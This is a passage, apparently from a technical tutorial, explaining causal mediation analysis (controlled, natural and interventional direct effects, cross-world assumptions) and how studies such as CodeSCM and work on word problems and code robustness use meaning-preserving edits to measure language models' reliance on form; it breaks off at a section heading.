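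Machine-learning studies divide in the same way. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) treats the direct path from an animal's class to its photograph as the stable signal and the path through the background as the spurious one. In *Long-Tailed Classification by Keeping the Good and Removing the Bad*, Tang, Huang and Zhang (2020) studied image classifiers trained on many examples of some classes and few of others. They argue that momentum, the running average of past updates that an optimiser adds to each new one, pulls every image's features towards a direction typical of the common classes. Their mediator is the part of the features that lies along this direction. To classify an image, they compute a second score with that part kept and the rest blanked out, then subtract it from the ordinary score to get a total direct effect. *Beyond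 Surface Structure* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats the meaning of a question as the direct path to the answer and its surface form as the mediator.

| Study | Cause → effect | Mediator | Direct path treated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | Numbers → model's answer | Correct result | Fault |
| Niu and colleagues | Question → model's answer | Combined meaning of image and question | Mostly fault |
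| Li and colleagues | Class → photograph | Background | Signal |
| Tang and colleagues | Image features → model's score | Component typical of common classes | Signal |
| Han and colleagues | Question → model's answer | Surface form | Signal |

The arrows in Li and colleagues' graph run from the class to the photograph, because the graph describes how the data come about. The other graphs describe how a model gets from its input to an answer. Even if a direct effect is stable in the data, a model trained on those data may not rely on it.

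A mediated path can also be partly useful. Tang and colleagues point out that a rare object's resemblance to a television or a sofa is a fair clue that it belongs in a living room and may be a remote control. They therefore keep the mediated path during training and subtract its contribution only at prediction time.

### Choosing between the effects

The controlled direct effect suits a question about one kind of input. In the review example, the effect of excited form is 0.30 for complaints and 0.35 for praise, so a firm that uses the model only on complaints needs the 0.30 figure. However, subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect does not give an indirect effect. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that the remainder can differ from zero even when the treatment does not affect the mediator. For example, if half of the reviews in each form were praise, the total effect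 of form would be 0.325. Subtracting 0.30 would leave 0.025, even though form would have no indirect effect through whether a review is praise or a complaint.

The natural direct effect suits an audit of a model's behaviour on a real collection of inputs, because each input keeps its own meaning. The total indirect effect suits methods that aim to keep only the mediated signal, such as counterfactual VQA (Niu et al.), which uses it to answer questions. This works when the mediator in the graph represents the meaning. If the mediator represents the background, subtracting the direct effect from the total effect would discard the meaning-based signal.

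An interventional direct effect is useful when the analyst can match the mix of meanings in two sets of texts but cannot pair each text with a twin. It replaces the mediator of each case with a random draw G from a chosen distribution:

IDE = E[Y(1, G)] − E[Y(0, G)],

where E is the average over cases and draws. Suppose half the reviews in a collection are flat and half are excited, and that praise makes up 20% of the flat ones and 80% of the excited ones. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Causal Mediation via Conditional Generative Modeling*, draw the mediator from its distribution under the reference input, which here gives 0.31, as in the earlier calculation of the natural direct effect. Ghassami (2026), in *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity*, draws it from the distribution in the whole collection, half praise and half complaint, which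 gives 0.325. Both are averages over a population of texts and don't describe what would happen to any particular one.

Ghassami's version helps when the direction of an arrow is in doubt. Reviewers usually have an opinion before they add exclamation marks, so in collected reviews the meaning may cause the form. The meaning is then a confounder, no effect of form passes through it, and the direct effect of form is its whole effect, 0.325. If the form affects the meaning instead, the natural direct effect is 0.31. Ghassami proves that no single formula applied to the data gives the correct direct effect under both graphs, because the same data can arise from either. The difference of 0.015 in this example is the interaction between form and meaning, 0.05, multiplied by the difference between the share of praise in the whole collection, 0.5, and the share among flat reviews, 0.2. Without the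 interaction, it would be zero. The interventional effect of 0.325 has a causal meaning under either graph.

### Mediators left out of the graph

Pearl defines a direct effect as an influence that other variables in the model do not mediate. Adding a variable to the graph can therefore shrink a direct effect even though the system under study has not changed.

Suppose a model grades history answers from 0 to 1, and an analyst suspects that it rewards length. The analyst compares short answers with long ones and includes one mediator, whether the main claim is correct. Unknown to the analyst, the model adds 0.40 for a correct claim, 0.32 for supporting evidence and 0.04 for length itself. The claim is correct in 50% of short answers and 75% of long ones. Supporting evidence appears in 20% of short answers and 70% of long ones. Correctness and evidence do not influence each other.

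The total effect of length is 0.04 + 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.30, where the second term is the path through correctness and the third is the path through evidence. If the analyst holds only correctness fixed, 0.20 remains, and the analyst wrongly reports that two thirds of the effect of length bypasses the quality of the answer. Of that 0.20, 0.16 comes from evidence, which any teacher would reward. Adding evidence to the graph as a second mediator reduces the direct effect to 0.04.

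The opposite mistake hides a shortcut. If the analyst had used human graders' marks as the mediator, and length influenced those marks, some of the model's bias toward long answers would count as mediated signal.

Listing more mediators only partly solves the problem for text. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) examines how to estimate the effect of one aspect of a text on an outcome while accounting for the rest of the text. Describing the rest more fully leaves less out, which the study calls fidelity. But it also reduces overlap, because it becomes harder to find texts that differ only in the aspect of interest. The analyst therefore has to balance fidelity against overlap.

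### What the analyst has to assume

When an analyst has only a record of inputs and outputs, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives four assumptions under which natural effects can be identified from the data. Three of them rule out unmeasured confounding: after adjustment for measured variables, no hidden common cause may link the input with the output, the input with the mediator, or the mediator with the output. Randomising the input guarantees the first two but not the third. Suppose reviews of expensive hotels are more often favourable and more often contain the word "suite", which the model scores highly. Comparing praise with complaints would then partly compare expensive hotels with cheap ones, even if the analyst had assigned the exclamation marks at random.

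The fourth assumption is cross-world independence. For a natural direct effect, it requires Y(1, m) to be independent of M(0). In words, the meaning that a case would have under the reference input must carry no information about how the model would respond to that case under the changed input with the meaning set to m. Given all four assumptions, the unobserved term in the natural direct effect is

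E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y | X = 1, M = m] · P(M = m | X = 0).

Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, give a medical example in which only the cross-world assumption fails. Knee surgery improves quality of life, partly by raising walking speed. Suppose a gene slows walking in people who have not had surgery and worsens scarring in those who have. Because the gene affects only walking speed in the world without surgery and only quality of life in the world with it, it is not an ordinary confounder, and the usual checks for confounders would not find a problem. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) notes that critics object to the cross-world assumption mainly because even an experiment cannot verify it. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) calls it the most controversial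 of the independence assumptions.

Without the cross-world assumption, the data give only a range for the natural direct effect. If the numbers in the review example are the shares of reviews that the model calls favourable, and praise again makes up 20% of the flat reviews, the bounds that Andrews and Didelez present put the effect between 0.17 and 0.42. The formula above gives 0.31. More data of the same kind would not narrow the range.

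Interventional effects avoid the problem because a random draw does not depend on what the same case would have been like in another world. They can also still be identified when the input affects a confounder of the mediator and the output. Andrews and Didelez show that natural effects generally cannot be identified in that situation, even if the analyst has measured the confounder.

### What rerunning a model makes easier

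Andrews and Didelez report that checking the cross-world assumption would require a repeated trial with no carryover between runs. Such a trial is possible with a model that has fixed weights and no memory. The analyst also chooses the inputs, so no hidden factor determines which version the model receives.

If the mediator is a component inside the model, the analyst can produce the cross-world outcome. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) describes the standard procedure. The analyst runs the model on a clean prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt. The analyst then repeats the corrupted run with one saved activation put back. The difference between the outputs of the last two runs is the indirect effect through that activation. Each prompt yields its own result, so the analyst does not have to assume that the potential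 outcomes are independent.

A latent semantic mediator has no known location in the network, so the analyst cannot save it and put it back in this way. A learned summary of the text, such as an embedding (a list of numbers that a network produces to represent the text), could be used instead, but it may omit information that matters for the causal analysis. *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* (Cao, 2026) examines this problem in summaries that compress patients' medical records so that analysts can adjust for confounding. Cao proves that no training objective based on the records alone can certify that a summary retains what the causal analysis needs. A summary can lose arbitrarily little reconstruction accuracy and still cause arbitrarily large bias. In one simulation, the summary dropped a rare but moderately strong confounder, and the confidence intervals for the indirect effect contained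 the true value only 2% of the time. Text embeddings may fail in the same way. For example, if an embedding lost the word "not", an analyst could still reconstruct most of a review from it, but the review's meaning would be reversed.

Cao found that a simple check of predictive performance flagged the faulty summary in every simulated run. But such a check needs data on the exposure, mediator or outcome, and when the mediator is meaning, there are no recorded values of it to predict.

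### A full example: deep and surface structure

Han and colleagues set out to measure how much language models rely on a question's meaning. They call the core meaning "deep structure" and the wording and format "surface structure". In their graph, the question affects the answer along two paths, one through each structure. They define the direct effect as the effect through deep structure and the indirect effect as the effect through surface structure.

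They define two edits. The edit T = 0 changes the form and preserves the meaning, while T = 1 changes both. Let s(T) be the form that results from an edit, and Y₀ the model's answer to the original question. The direct causal effect (DCE) of the meaning is then

DCE = E[Y(1, s(1)) − Y₀] − E[Y(0, s(1)) − Y₀].

The last expectation requires a question that has its original meaning but the form it would have had if its meaning had changed. No such question exists. For example, if the original is "What is 50 times 20?" and the edit hides the 50, the analyst would need a question that hides the 50 but still means 50 times 20. Even if the cross-world assumption held, the formula for natural effects would not apply, because it requires every relevant combination of input and mediator to be possible, and this one is not.

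Han and colleagues therefore replace s(1) in the last term with s(0), the form after an ordinary surface edit. They also count changed answers instead of subtracting them, since many answers are words:

AICE = P(the answer changes after the surface edit),

ADCE = P(the answer changes after the meaning edit) − AICE.

AICE and ADCE stand for approximated indirect and direct causal effect. ADCE runs from −1 to 1, and a model that used only the meaning would score 1. If the surface edits do preserve the meaning, AICE corresponds to the direct effect of form in the review example. AICE is therefore the relevant measure for finding shortcuts, despite the word "indirect" in its name.

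#### The edits and the results

For multiplication, school arithmetic and word unscrambling, the meaning edit masked a key word, such as a number, and the surface edit masked the nearest non-key word, such as "is". For logical entailment and common-sense questions, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rephrase each question so that a different answer became correct, then change as few words as possible to make the original answer correct again. Claude answered each new question as a check. For example, the answer to one common-sense question, about what people practise by reading a newspaper, was "literacy". In the meaning edit, people wrapped gifts in newspaper, and in the surface edit, they read articles.

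The researchers tested 12 models from the Llama, Mistral, GPT and Claude families on these five tasks. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ADCE was positive for most models and rose with accuracy. GPT and Claude models depended more on meaning than on form, whereas Llama models were more sensitive to form, though the larger ones were less so. On entailment, Llama-3-8B had an ADCE of −0.071 and an accuracy of 45.7%. Adding instructions and two worked examples to the prompt raised its ADCE to 0.455 without changing its weights, so the measure describes a model together with its prompt.

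As a control, the researchers gave Llama-3-70B random weights. It produced gibberish and scored zero on both accuracy and ADCE. This result is almost uninformative, because the method edits only questions that the model first answers correctly, and the control answered none correctly. A better control would be a competent model whose answers are known not to depend on meaning.

Their test on CivilComments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity, comes closer to that. The researchers fine-tuned two Llama-3 models on comments in which mentions of an identity tended to go with toxicity, with 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of the training comments fitting this pattern. As that share rose, accuracy on new comments that fitted the pattern stayed high, but ADCE fell. On comments that broke the pattern, accuracy and ADCE moved together. We cannot tell from accuracy on fitting comments whether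 a model has detected toxicity or only an identity, because both lead to the same label. Editing the comment can separate them. The fitting comments had toxicity ratings above 0.8 or below 0.2, while the others were divided at 0.5. This is a weakness of the test, because raising the share of fitting comments also made the training examples more clear-cut.

#### How good the approximation is

After the substitution, ADCE compares an edit that changes both meaning and form with one that changes only form. It therefore measures the total effect of switching from the second edit to the first, which equals the intended direct effect only if both edits disturb the form equally. Suppose hiding a number changes 95% of answers and hiding a minor word changes 20%, so ADCE is 0.75. If the disturbance to form from hiding the number would alone change 30% of answers, the direct effect is 0.65. Choosing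 neighbouring words reduces this error, but nobody can measure the error that remains.

Masking a number also leaves the question without an answer, so nearly any response counts as a change. For Llama-3-8B on multiplication, Han and colleagues report an ADCE of 0.733 and an AICE of 0.264. These sum to 0.997, so the meaning edits changed 99.7% of answers. When they added typing errors to the questions, that share stayed above 99% at every noise level, while ADCE fell as low as 0.438. Almost all the variation in ADCE on this task therefore came from sensitivity to form. A model that had memorised the products of pairs of numbers could also score as well as one that multiplied.

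The rephrased questions have a different problem, because Claude checks only that the answer is unchanged, and the meaning can still change. One original question asks what people aim to do at work, and its "surface" edit asks about overtime hours. Another asks whether having a pet implies having a dog, and its edit pairs a statement about a dog with one about a car. The answer to both versions is "no entailment", but the inference being tested is different. If a model gets the new question wrong, the error is counted as reliance on form.

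Guessing has a similar effect. On a task with two options, a model that guesses at random changes its answer after about half of all edits of either kind, which gives an ADCE of 0 and an AICE of 0.5. This may explain part of the correlation between ADCE and accuracy, since a larger share of weaker models' correct answers are lucky guesses.

Han and colleagues checked the method on synthetic data, in which meaning and form were single numbers and they knew the true effects. The estimates followed the true effects closely once the researchers rescaled both to run from 0 to 1. But in that simulation they applied the same change of form in both terms of the subtraction, which they could not do with real questions.

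## Editing the form of an input while keeping its meaning

Han and colleagues relied on a language model to check that their rephrased questions still had the same answer. Code allows a more reliable check, because researchers can run a program before and after an edit and compare what it does. That makes code generation, in which a model writes a program from a description, a good setting for meaning-preserving edits.

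*CodeSCM* (Gupta, Bhatt and Jana, 2025) uses such edits to measure direct effects in prompts for code-writing models. "SCM" stands for structural causal model, which is a causal graph together with its equations. One prompt asks for a Python function called `intersperse`, which inserts a given number between neighbouring elements of a list. The prompt contains a header that names the function and its inputs, a sentence of instructions, and examples such as `intersperse([], 4) == []`.

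### Four modalities and two meanings

Gupta and colleagues divide each prompt into four modalities: the instructions, the input-output examples, and two channels in the code, which has two because it is meant for both a computer and a human reader. The "algorithmic channel" is the code's syntax, including the inputs and their types. The "natural language channel" is the function's name, which is an arbitrary label to a computer but tells a reader what the function is for. The algorithmic channel in these prompts is little more than a header, so the results provide little evidence about prompts that include working code.

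The graph has two latent semantic mediators, the meaning of the code and the meaning of the language. The instructions affect the language meaning, the algorithmic code and the examples affect the code meaning, and the function's name affects both. Both meanings affect the program that the model writes, which is checked for correctness with a set of test cases. Each modality also has an arrow that bypasses both mediators, and Gupta and colleagues treat any effect along that arrow as spurious.

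They either edited each modality's form, intending to leave both meanings unchanged, or removed the modality from the prompt.

| Modality | Mediator | Edit | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Language meaning | Put "DOCSTRING:" in front | Delete them |
| Algorithmic code | Code meaning | Insert dead code, which never runs | Delete the code and name the function in words |
| Function name | Both | Put `func_` in front (`Method` in Java) | Replace the name with `func` |
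| Examples | Code meaning | Split each equality into two inequalities | Delete them |

The dead code was `if False:`, a condition that is never true, followed by a line that would have built a list of numbers. In the examples, an assertion that the output equals 2 became two assertions, one that it is at least 2 and one that it is at most 2.

Gupta and colleagues also wanted each edit to be independent of the prompt, so they avoided back-translation, which translates a sentence into another language and back, because the rewording it produces depends on the sentence. A fixed prefix looks less natural than a paraphrase but is less likely to alter the meaning.

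### From a natural direct effect to a difference in accuracy

Let X = 0 stand for the original prompt, X = 1 for the edited one and X = −1 for the one with the modality removed. Y is 1 if the model's program passes the tests and 0 if it fails. M stands for both mediators together. The natural direct effect of the edit is

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))].

The first term is the usual obstacle, since it combines the edited form with the meaning of the original. If the edit preserves the meaning of every prompt, however, then M(1) = M(0), and one can replace the other:

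E[Y(1, M(0))] = E[Y(1, M(1))].

The right-hand side is the model's average success on the edited prompts, which an experimenter can observe by running the model. The average of a variable that is 1 for success and 0 for failure is just the accuracy, so

NDE = accuracy on the edited prompts − accuracy on the original prompts.

This derivation does not need the cross-world independence assumption, because we observe both outcomes for each prompt. It also doesn't require locating or describing the mediators, provided that the edit doesn't change them. If it does, the difference in accuracy equals the natural direct effect plus the total indirect effect of the edit, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

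Gupta and colleagues define the effect as above but report it with the sign reversed, so a positive number means accuracy fell by that many points. The figures below follow that convention.

### What the edits and removals did

The three models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 Turbo was a leading general model in early 2024, WizardCoder is a code model with 15 billion parameters, and Llama-3 is a general model with 8 billion parameters. The two larger problem sets were HumanEval+, with 164 Python problems, and mMBPP+, with 399. The first number in each cell below is the accuracy lost by removing the modality, and the second is the accuracy lost by editing it.

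| | GPT-4 Turbo | WizardCoder | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HumanEval+, full prompt** | 81.71% | 53.05% | 55.49% |
| Instructions | 42.08 / 1.22 | 30.49 / 5.49 | 33.54 / 3.66 |
| Algorithmic code | 1.83 / 1.22 | 4.27 / 9.76 | 0.61 / 3.66 |
| Function name | 18.91 / 1.83 | 6.10 / 2.44 | 10.98 / 3.05 |
| Examples | 5.49 / 2.44 | 12.20 / 12.20 | 6.10 / 4.27 |
| **mMBPP+, full prompt** | 72.68% | 52.63% | 58.64% |
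| Instructions | 19.05 / 4.26 | 13.53 / 0.50 | 16.54 / 0.00 |
| Algorithmic code | 1.25 / 4.01 | 2.00 / 2.50 | 1.76 / 1.51 |
| Function name | 42.86 / 2.76 | 4.01 / 0.50 | 6.02 / 2.01 |
| Examples | 12.28 / 6.26 | 5.26 / 0.75 | 6.27 / 2.76 |

GPT-4 Turbo behaved much as one would hope on HumanEval+. Deleting the instructions lowered its score by 42.08 points, while putting a pointless prefix before them lowered it by 1.22 points, or two of the 164 problems. WizardCoder handled the examples less well, because splitting their equalities lowered its score exactly as much as deleting the examples. The split examples may have given it no help, or they may have hurt on some problems and helped on others.

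Splitting the examples had the largest direct effect of the four edits in every column except WizardCoder's on mMBPP+. Gupta and colleagues infer that the models were more robust to changes in language than to changes in code, and suggest instruction tuning as the reason. But the edits differ greatly in size. One adds a single word to the instructions, and another doubles the number of assertions. A larger edit to the instructions might have reversed the ranking. The effect of the same edit can also vary greatly between sets of problems. When the examples were split, WizardCoder lost 12.20 points on HumanEval+ and 0.75 on mMBPP+.

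Two smaller sets came from CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from real projects, and contained no examples. On the 35 Python functions, every edit that changed a model's accuracy raised it, though by at most three functions. On the 55 Java functions, adding dead code raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 43.64% to 61.82%.

The Java prompts suggest a possible explanation. Given only the start of a method, GPT-4 Turbo tended to wrap its program in an invented class, and the result failed. It did this less often when the method already contained dead code, and in the example that Gupta and colleagues print, it continued the method instead. The edit seems to have corrected the program's outer structure, not the reasoning behind it. This is a large direct effect by the definition above, and it shows that the model's output depended on form, but it is hard to call it a shortcut in the sense of a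 rule that predicts the answer from a misleading feature. Llama-3 invented a class in all 55 cases and scored zero on the full Java prompts.

#### Signs of memorised problems

GPT-4 Turbo still solved about 40% of HumanEval+ without instructions. Gupta and colleagues take such results as a sign that the models had memorised the benchmark, whose problems are public. This is weak evidence by itself, because the prompt still included the function's name and the examples, and a competent programmer could probably write `intersperse` from those alone.

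Replacing each function's name with `func` gave better evidence. GPT-4 Turbo still used the original name in 11.5% of its HumanEval+ programs and 7.2% of its mMBPP+ programs, and Llama-3 did so in 10.3% of its HumanEval+ programs. Some of those names may be easy to guess from the instructions, so a fairer estimate would need a comparison with new problems whose names had never been public.

GPT-4 Turbo lost 42.86 points on mMBPP+ when the function names were removed, the largest figure in the table, but memorisation makes this loss harder to interpret. The model may have used the names to work out what to do, or to recall known solutions. Another possibility is that mismatched names made some programs crash. After the removal, runtime errors' share of the failures rose by about 32 percentage points and wrong answers' share fell by about 31, so many of the new failures were crashes.

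### Why the direct effect cannot be subtracted from the total

Gupta and colleagues call the loss from removing a modality the total effect and the loss from editing it the direct effect. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the mediated signal (TIE = TE − NDE) only if both effects compare the same two inputs. The formula doesn't apply here because the total effect compares a modality that is present with one that is absent (X = 0 and X = −1), while the direct effect compares an original with an edited version (X = 0 and X = 1).

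WizardCoder's results on HumanEval+ show why subtracting one loss from the other can mislead. The model lost 4.27 points without the algorithmic code and 9.76 with dead code added. The difference is −5.49, but this doesn't mean that the code's meaning made the model worse. Nor does the difference of exactly zero for the examples mean that their meaning contributed nothing. Deleting the header adds no text to the prompt, but dead code adds text that may distract the model, so the loss from deletion need not be larger than the loss from dead code.

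For the same reason, dividing the effect of the prefix by the effect of the instructions doesn't give the share of the instructions' effect that bypasses their meaning. For GPT-4 Turbo, this ratio is about 3% (1.22 points for the prefix and 42.08 for the instructions).

Each comparison has its own decomposition. For the edit, the total effect and the direct effect are the same number, because the analyst has assumed that the mediators don't move, and the indirect effect is zero. For the removal, the direct effect would be

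E[Y(−1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))],

and the first term calls for a prompt that lacks, say, the examples but still conveys everything they conveyed. An analyst could describe the examples in words, but that would change the instructions. Gupta and colleagues come close to this when they remove the algorithmic code, since they add a sentence telling the model to create a function with the original name. Some of the meaning therefore survives the removal, which may be one reason why it cost GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 less than two points each on HumanEval+.

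The losses are still useful for comparing models on the same edit, or on the same removal.

### Edits that change the meaning after all

The derivation requires M(1) = M(0), which the split assertion does not always satisfy. For ordinary numbers, "at least 2" and "at most 2" together mean "equal to 2", but some types of data have no order. According to Python's documentation, comparing two dictionaries with "less than" or "greater than" signs raises an error, but testing them for equality does not. If the right answer to a problem is a dictionary, a correct program passes the original assertion and crashes on both of the new ones. The same happens if the right answer is `None`, Python's value for "nothing".

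In those cases the edited examples contradict the instructions, so any loss of accuracy is partly mediated signal. A tester could leave out such problems or use a double negation such as `assert not f(x) != y`, which needs no order. Gupta and colleagues tried this as a second edit.

Even when the two versions are logically equivalent, a reader may interpret them differently. Someone who writes two inequalities usually has a range in mind. In one problem, the task was to find the item that occurs most often in a list, and the example's answer was 2. When the equality in the example was split into two inequalities, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a program with a logical error. The unfamiliar form may have caused the error, or the inequalities may have suggested that the answer was a quantity rather than an item.

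Editing code poses a further difficulty because an edit can preserve one mediator, the code meaning, while changing the other, the language meaning. Renaming a variable from `total_price` to `queue` does not change the program's behaviour, but it removes a helpful clue for the reader and adds a false one. The `func_` prefix avoids this by keeping the old name visible. Many larger tests of code models check only the program's behaviour, so their results may mix the direct effect of form with the effect of a changed language meaning.

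### Tests on newer models

In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) edited whole projects rather than single functions. They gave coding agents 54 real software issues to fix. A coding agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the program that lets the model read files, run commands and make changes. Before each test run, the researchers rewrote parts of the project without altering its behaviour, using three methods drawn at random from a list of 14. Some methods were ordinary tidying, such as swapping the two branches of a condition, while others were stranger, such as inserting dead code.

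In a large project, it is hard to be sure that a rewrite leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Replacing a + b with b + a is safe for numbers, but turns "ab" into "ba" if a and b are text. Some programs inspect their own structure, so even code that never runs can change what they do. Mahmud and colleagues applied each method wherever it fitted in three projects and ran about 43,000 tests, all of which gave the same results as before. They also ran each issue's own tests on every rewritten project before giving it to an agent. They describe these checks as evidence, not proof, because tests cover only part of a program's behaviour.

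They paired two scaffolds with four models from 2025 or 2026 (Qwen 3.6-27B, Claude Opus 4.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5) and ran each pair on two benchmarks. For each of the 16 combinations, they ran every issue 20 times on the original project and 20 times on different rewritten versions. Success rates were lower on the rewritten versions in 13 combinations, and the drop was statistically distinguishable from zero in six. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark, and three issues accounted for about two thirds of it.

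These losses are small compared with WizardCoder's 12.20 points, although the tasks are too different to compare directly. The losses also depended on the scaffold as well as the model. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost the least of the four models with one scaffold (0.2 points) and the most with the other (5.2 points). Accuracy doesn't measure the whole effect, because the rewritten projects also raised the cost of the agents' work by as much as 23.0% in successful runs.

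Individual runs show some of the ways form mattered. Several of the dead strings and methods contained keywords from the issue description. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 searched the project for such a keyword and was misled by the decoys. A human engineer doing the same search would have found them too, so this looks more like a change in the language meaning than a shortcut. In another run, MiniMax noticed that the latest commit had introduced the odd code and reverted it. It was then working on the original project, so that run contributed little to the estimate of the direct effect.

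#### When the original is the unusual case

A second recent test gives much larger numbers, but they are harder to interpret. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict the output of short Python functions from CruxEval, a public benchmark. They rewrote the functions by swapping operands or blocks, changing the type of loop and inserting dead code. Separately, they replaced all the names with common but irrelevant ones from other projects. They also tried new inputs, and in another test they changed only the prompt, adding instructions to watch for data types and errors.

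| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.24% | 99.24% | 97.20% |
| Form of the program | 76.40% | 95.79% | 87.92% |
| Names in the program | 75.75% | 98.37% | 93.88% |
| Inputs | 79.61% | 99.36% | 96.61% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 76.17% | 99.42% | 97.08% |

The last two rows cover 684 of the functions, on which the unchanged scores were nearly the same as in the first row.

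The drop of almost 23 points in the second row is doubtful evidence of a direct effect of form in GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, because its accuracy also fell to between 76% and 80% when the input or the instructions changed. A new input changes the right answer, but a model that works through the program should handle it about as well as the old one. New instructions leave the program untouched. GPT-5.2's accuracy seems to have depended on the benchmark appearing in exactly its published form.

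Memorisation would produce this pattern, and so might a quirk in how the model responded to the original prompt. Spiess and colleagues attribute some of the mistakes under the new instructions to wrongly predicted errors but leave the rest unexplained. In either case, the measured effect overstates how much the form of code matters to GPT-5.2 in general, because the reference input is an original program on which the model did unusually well. A better experiment would compare the original and rewritten programs on new inputs. Spiess and colleagues leave combined changes of this kind to later work.

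The evidence is cleaner for GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model from August 2025. New inputs and new instructions hardly affected it, but rewriting the programs lowered its score by 9.28 points and renaming lowered it by 3.32. For Gemini 3 Pro, the corresponding drops were 3.45 and 0.87. Form therefore still had a direct effect on these models, though a modest one for Gemini.

#### Gains and losses that cancel

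A difference in accuracy can also understate the effect of a prompt's form, because it measures only the net change. If an edit to the form breaks ten correct programs and fixes ten incorrect ones, accuracy stays the same even though twenty results changed.

*Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) found cases in two benchmarks where models predicted the right output only after a meaning-preserving edit. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examined 52 problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved only after the prompt was reworded. In 14 of them, new variable names seemed to stop the model from reproducing a familiar but faulty solution. Not all of these rewordings preserved the prompt's meaning, but they also show that an edit can help on some problems, which can offset losses on others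 in an average. Llama-3's direct effect of 0.00 for the "DOCSTRING:" prefix on mMBPP+ could therefore mean that the prefix had no effect on any problem, or that its effects cancelled out.

### Arithmetic word problems

One way to avoid the cancelling is to count every changed answer, whether it was right or wrong before. Stolfo and colleagues do this in their study of arithmetic word problems, where the correct result is the mediator.

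One edit to the numbers changed 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each to 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each, keeping the answer at 130. One edit to the wording replaced an order of 6 cases of 17 T-shirts with 17 friends going on a roller coaster that costs 6 tickets a ride. To measure the total effect of the numbers, another edit changed sharing 87 candies among 29 friends to sharing 35 among 5, which changed the answer from 3 to 7.

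This design avoids the mismatch in CodeSCM, because the total and direct effects both compare one complete problem with another. The two effects still use different pairs of problems, so the difference between them is not strictly an indirect effect. The difference is still interpretable, because only a model that follows the correct result has a high total effect and a low direct effect. A model that always answers 10 scores zero on both, and a model that answers at random scores close to 1 on both.

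The problems came from 437 templates with two numbers and 307 with three. Stolfo and colleagues used only numbers from 1 to 300 and turned each question into an unfinished statement, such as "the number of trees that he will have is". The model had to give the answer without first writing out any working. Models that reason through a problem before answering might behave differently.

#### Two measures of change

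The simpler measure records whether the model's most probable answer changes. The other one tracks confidence. Let g be the correct result before the intervention and g′ the correct result after it, and let P and P′ be the probabilities that the model assigns before and after. The relative change in confidence is

½ × [ (P(g) − P′(g)) / P′(g) + (P′(g′) − P(g′)) / P(g′) ].

When the result stays the same, g′ = g. In that case, if the model's probability for the correct result falls from 0.50 to 0.25, the two terms are 1 and −0.5, and the measure is 0.25. If the result changes, and the model's probability for the old result falls from 0.02 to 0.0001 while its probability for the new one rises from 0.0001 to 0.02, both terms and the measure are 199.

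In this invented case, the total effect is about 800 times the direct effect, although the model never assigns a correct result a probability above 2%. The measure divides by small probabilities, so it can become very large even when the model gets nothing right. It is useful for detecting whether a model has some information about the result, but not for judging whether its answers are reliable.

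#### Results by model size

The two measures gave different results for the larger models without instruction tuning. With the confidence measure, the total effect of the numbers was about 30 times the direct effect for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and about 1,000 times for GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion. With the other measure, the total effect was barely larger than the direct effect, because these models changed their answers almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed.

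Versions of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters did much better. The strongest, Davinci-003, changed its answer after 17% of the number edits that preserved the result and almost all of those that altered it. It was more easily disturbed by a new story than by new numbers, while the opposite was true of the models without instruction tuning.

Size alone does not explain the improvement. Within the LLaMA family, the gap between the total and direct effects grew with size, from 7 to 30 billion parameters. But the smallest LLaMA had a gap of 9.0 points, compared with 5.2 for the much larger GPT-NeoX. Instruction tuning alone also made little difference. Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of the smallest LLaMA, had a gap of 9.5 points. It changed its answers less often after both kinds of edit, so it was steadier but also less responsive to changes in the correct result. The versions of GPT-3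 differed in several aspects of their training, and OpenAI had not published enough detail for Stolfo and colleagues to separate their effects.

As a check, Stolfo and colleagues deleted the question from each problem. The total and direct effects then became roughly equal, as expected when the text doesn't specify what to calculate. This makes it less likely that the models were reproducing memorized answers from familiar stories.

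On problems with three numbers, Davinci-003 lost most of its advantage. Its answer changed in 87% of cases where the correct result stayed the same, up from 17%. Poor arithmetic alone could produce such rates. Suppose a model answers each version of a problem correctly with probability a, independently, and its wrong answers almost never coincide. Its two answers then agree only when both are right, so they differ with probability 1 − a². A rate of 17% corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%, and a rate of 87% to an accuracy of about 36%.

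## Blocking one modality and subtracting its direct effect

Editing the form of an input reveals a direct effect only if the edit preserves the meaning. For questions about pictures, we can instead remove the picture. Picture and question then have no combined meaning, so the model's answer must come from the question alone. Counterfactual VQA, a method Niu and colleagues introduced in 2020, calculates how strongly the question alone favours each answer and subtracts that from the answer's ordinary score.

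### Three branches and a constant

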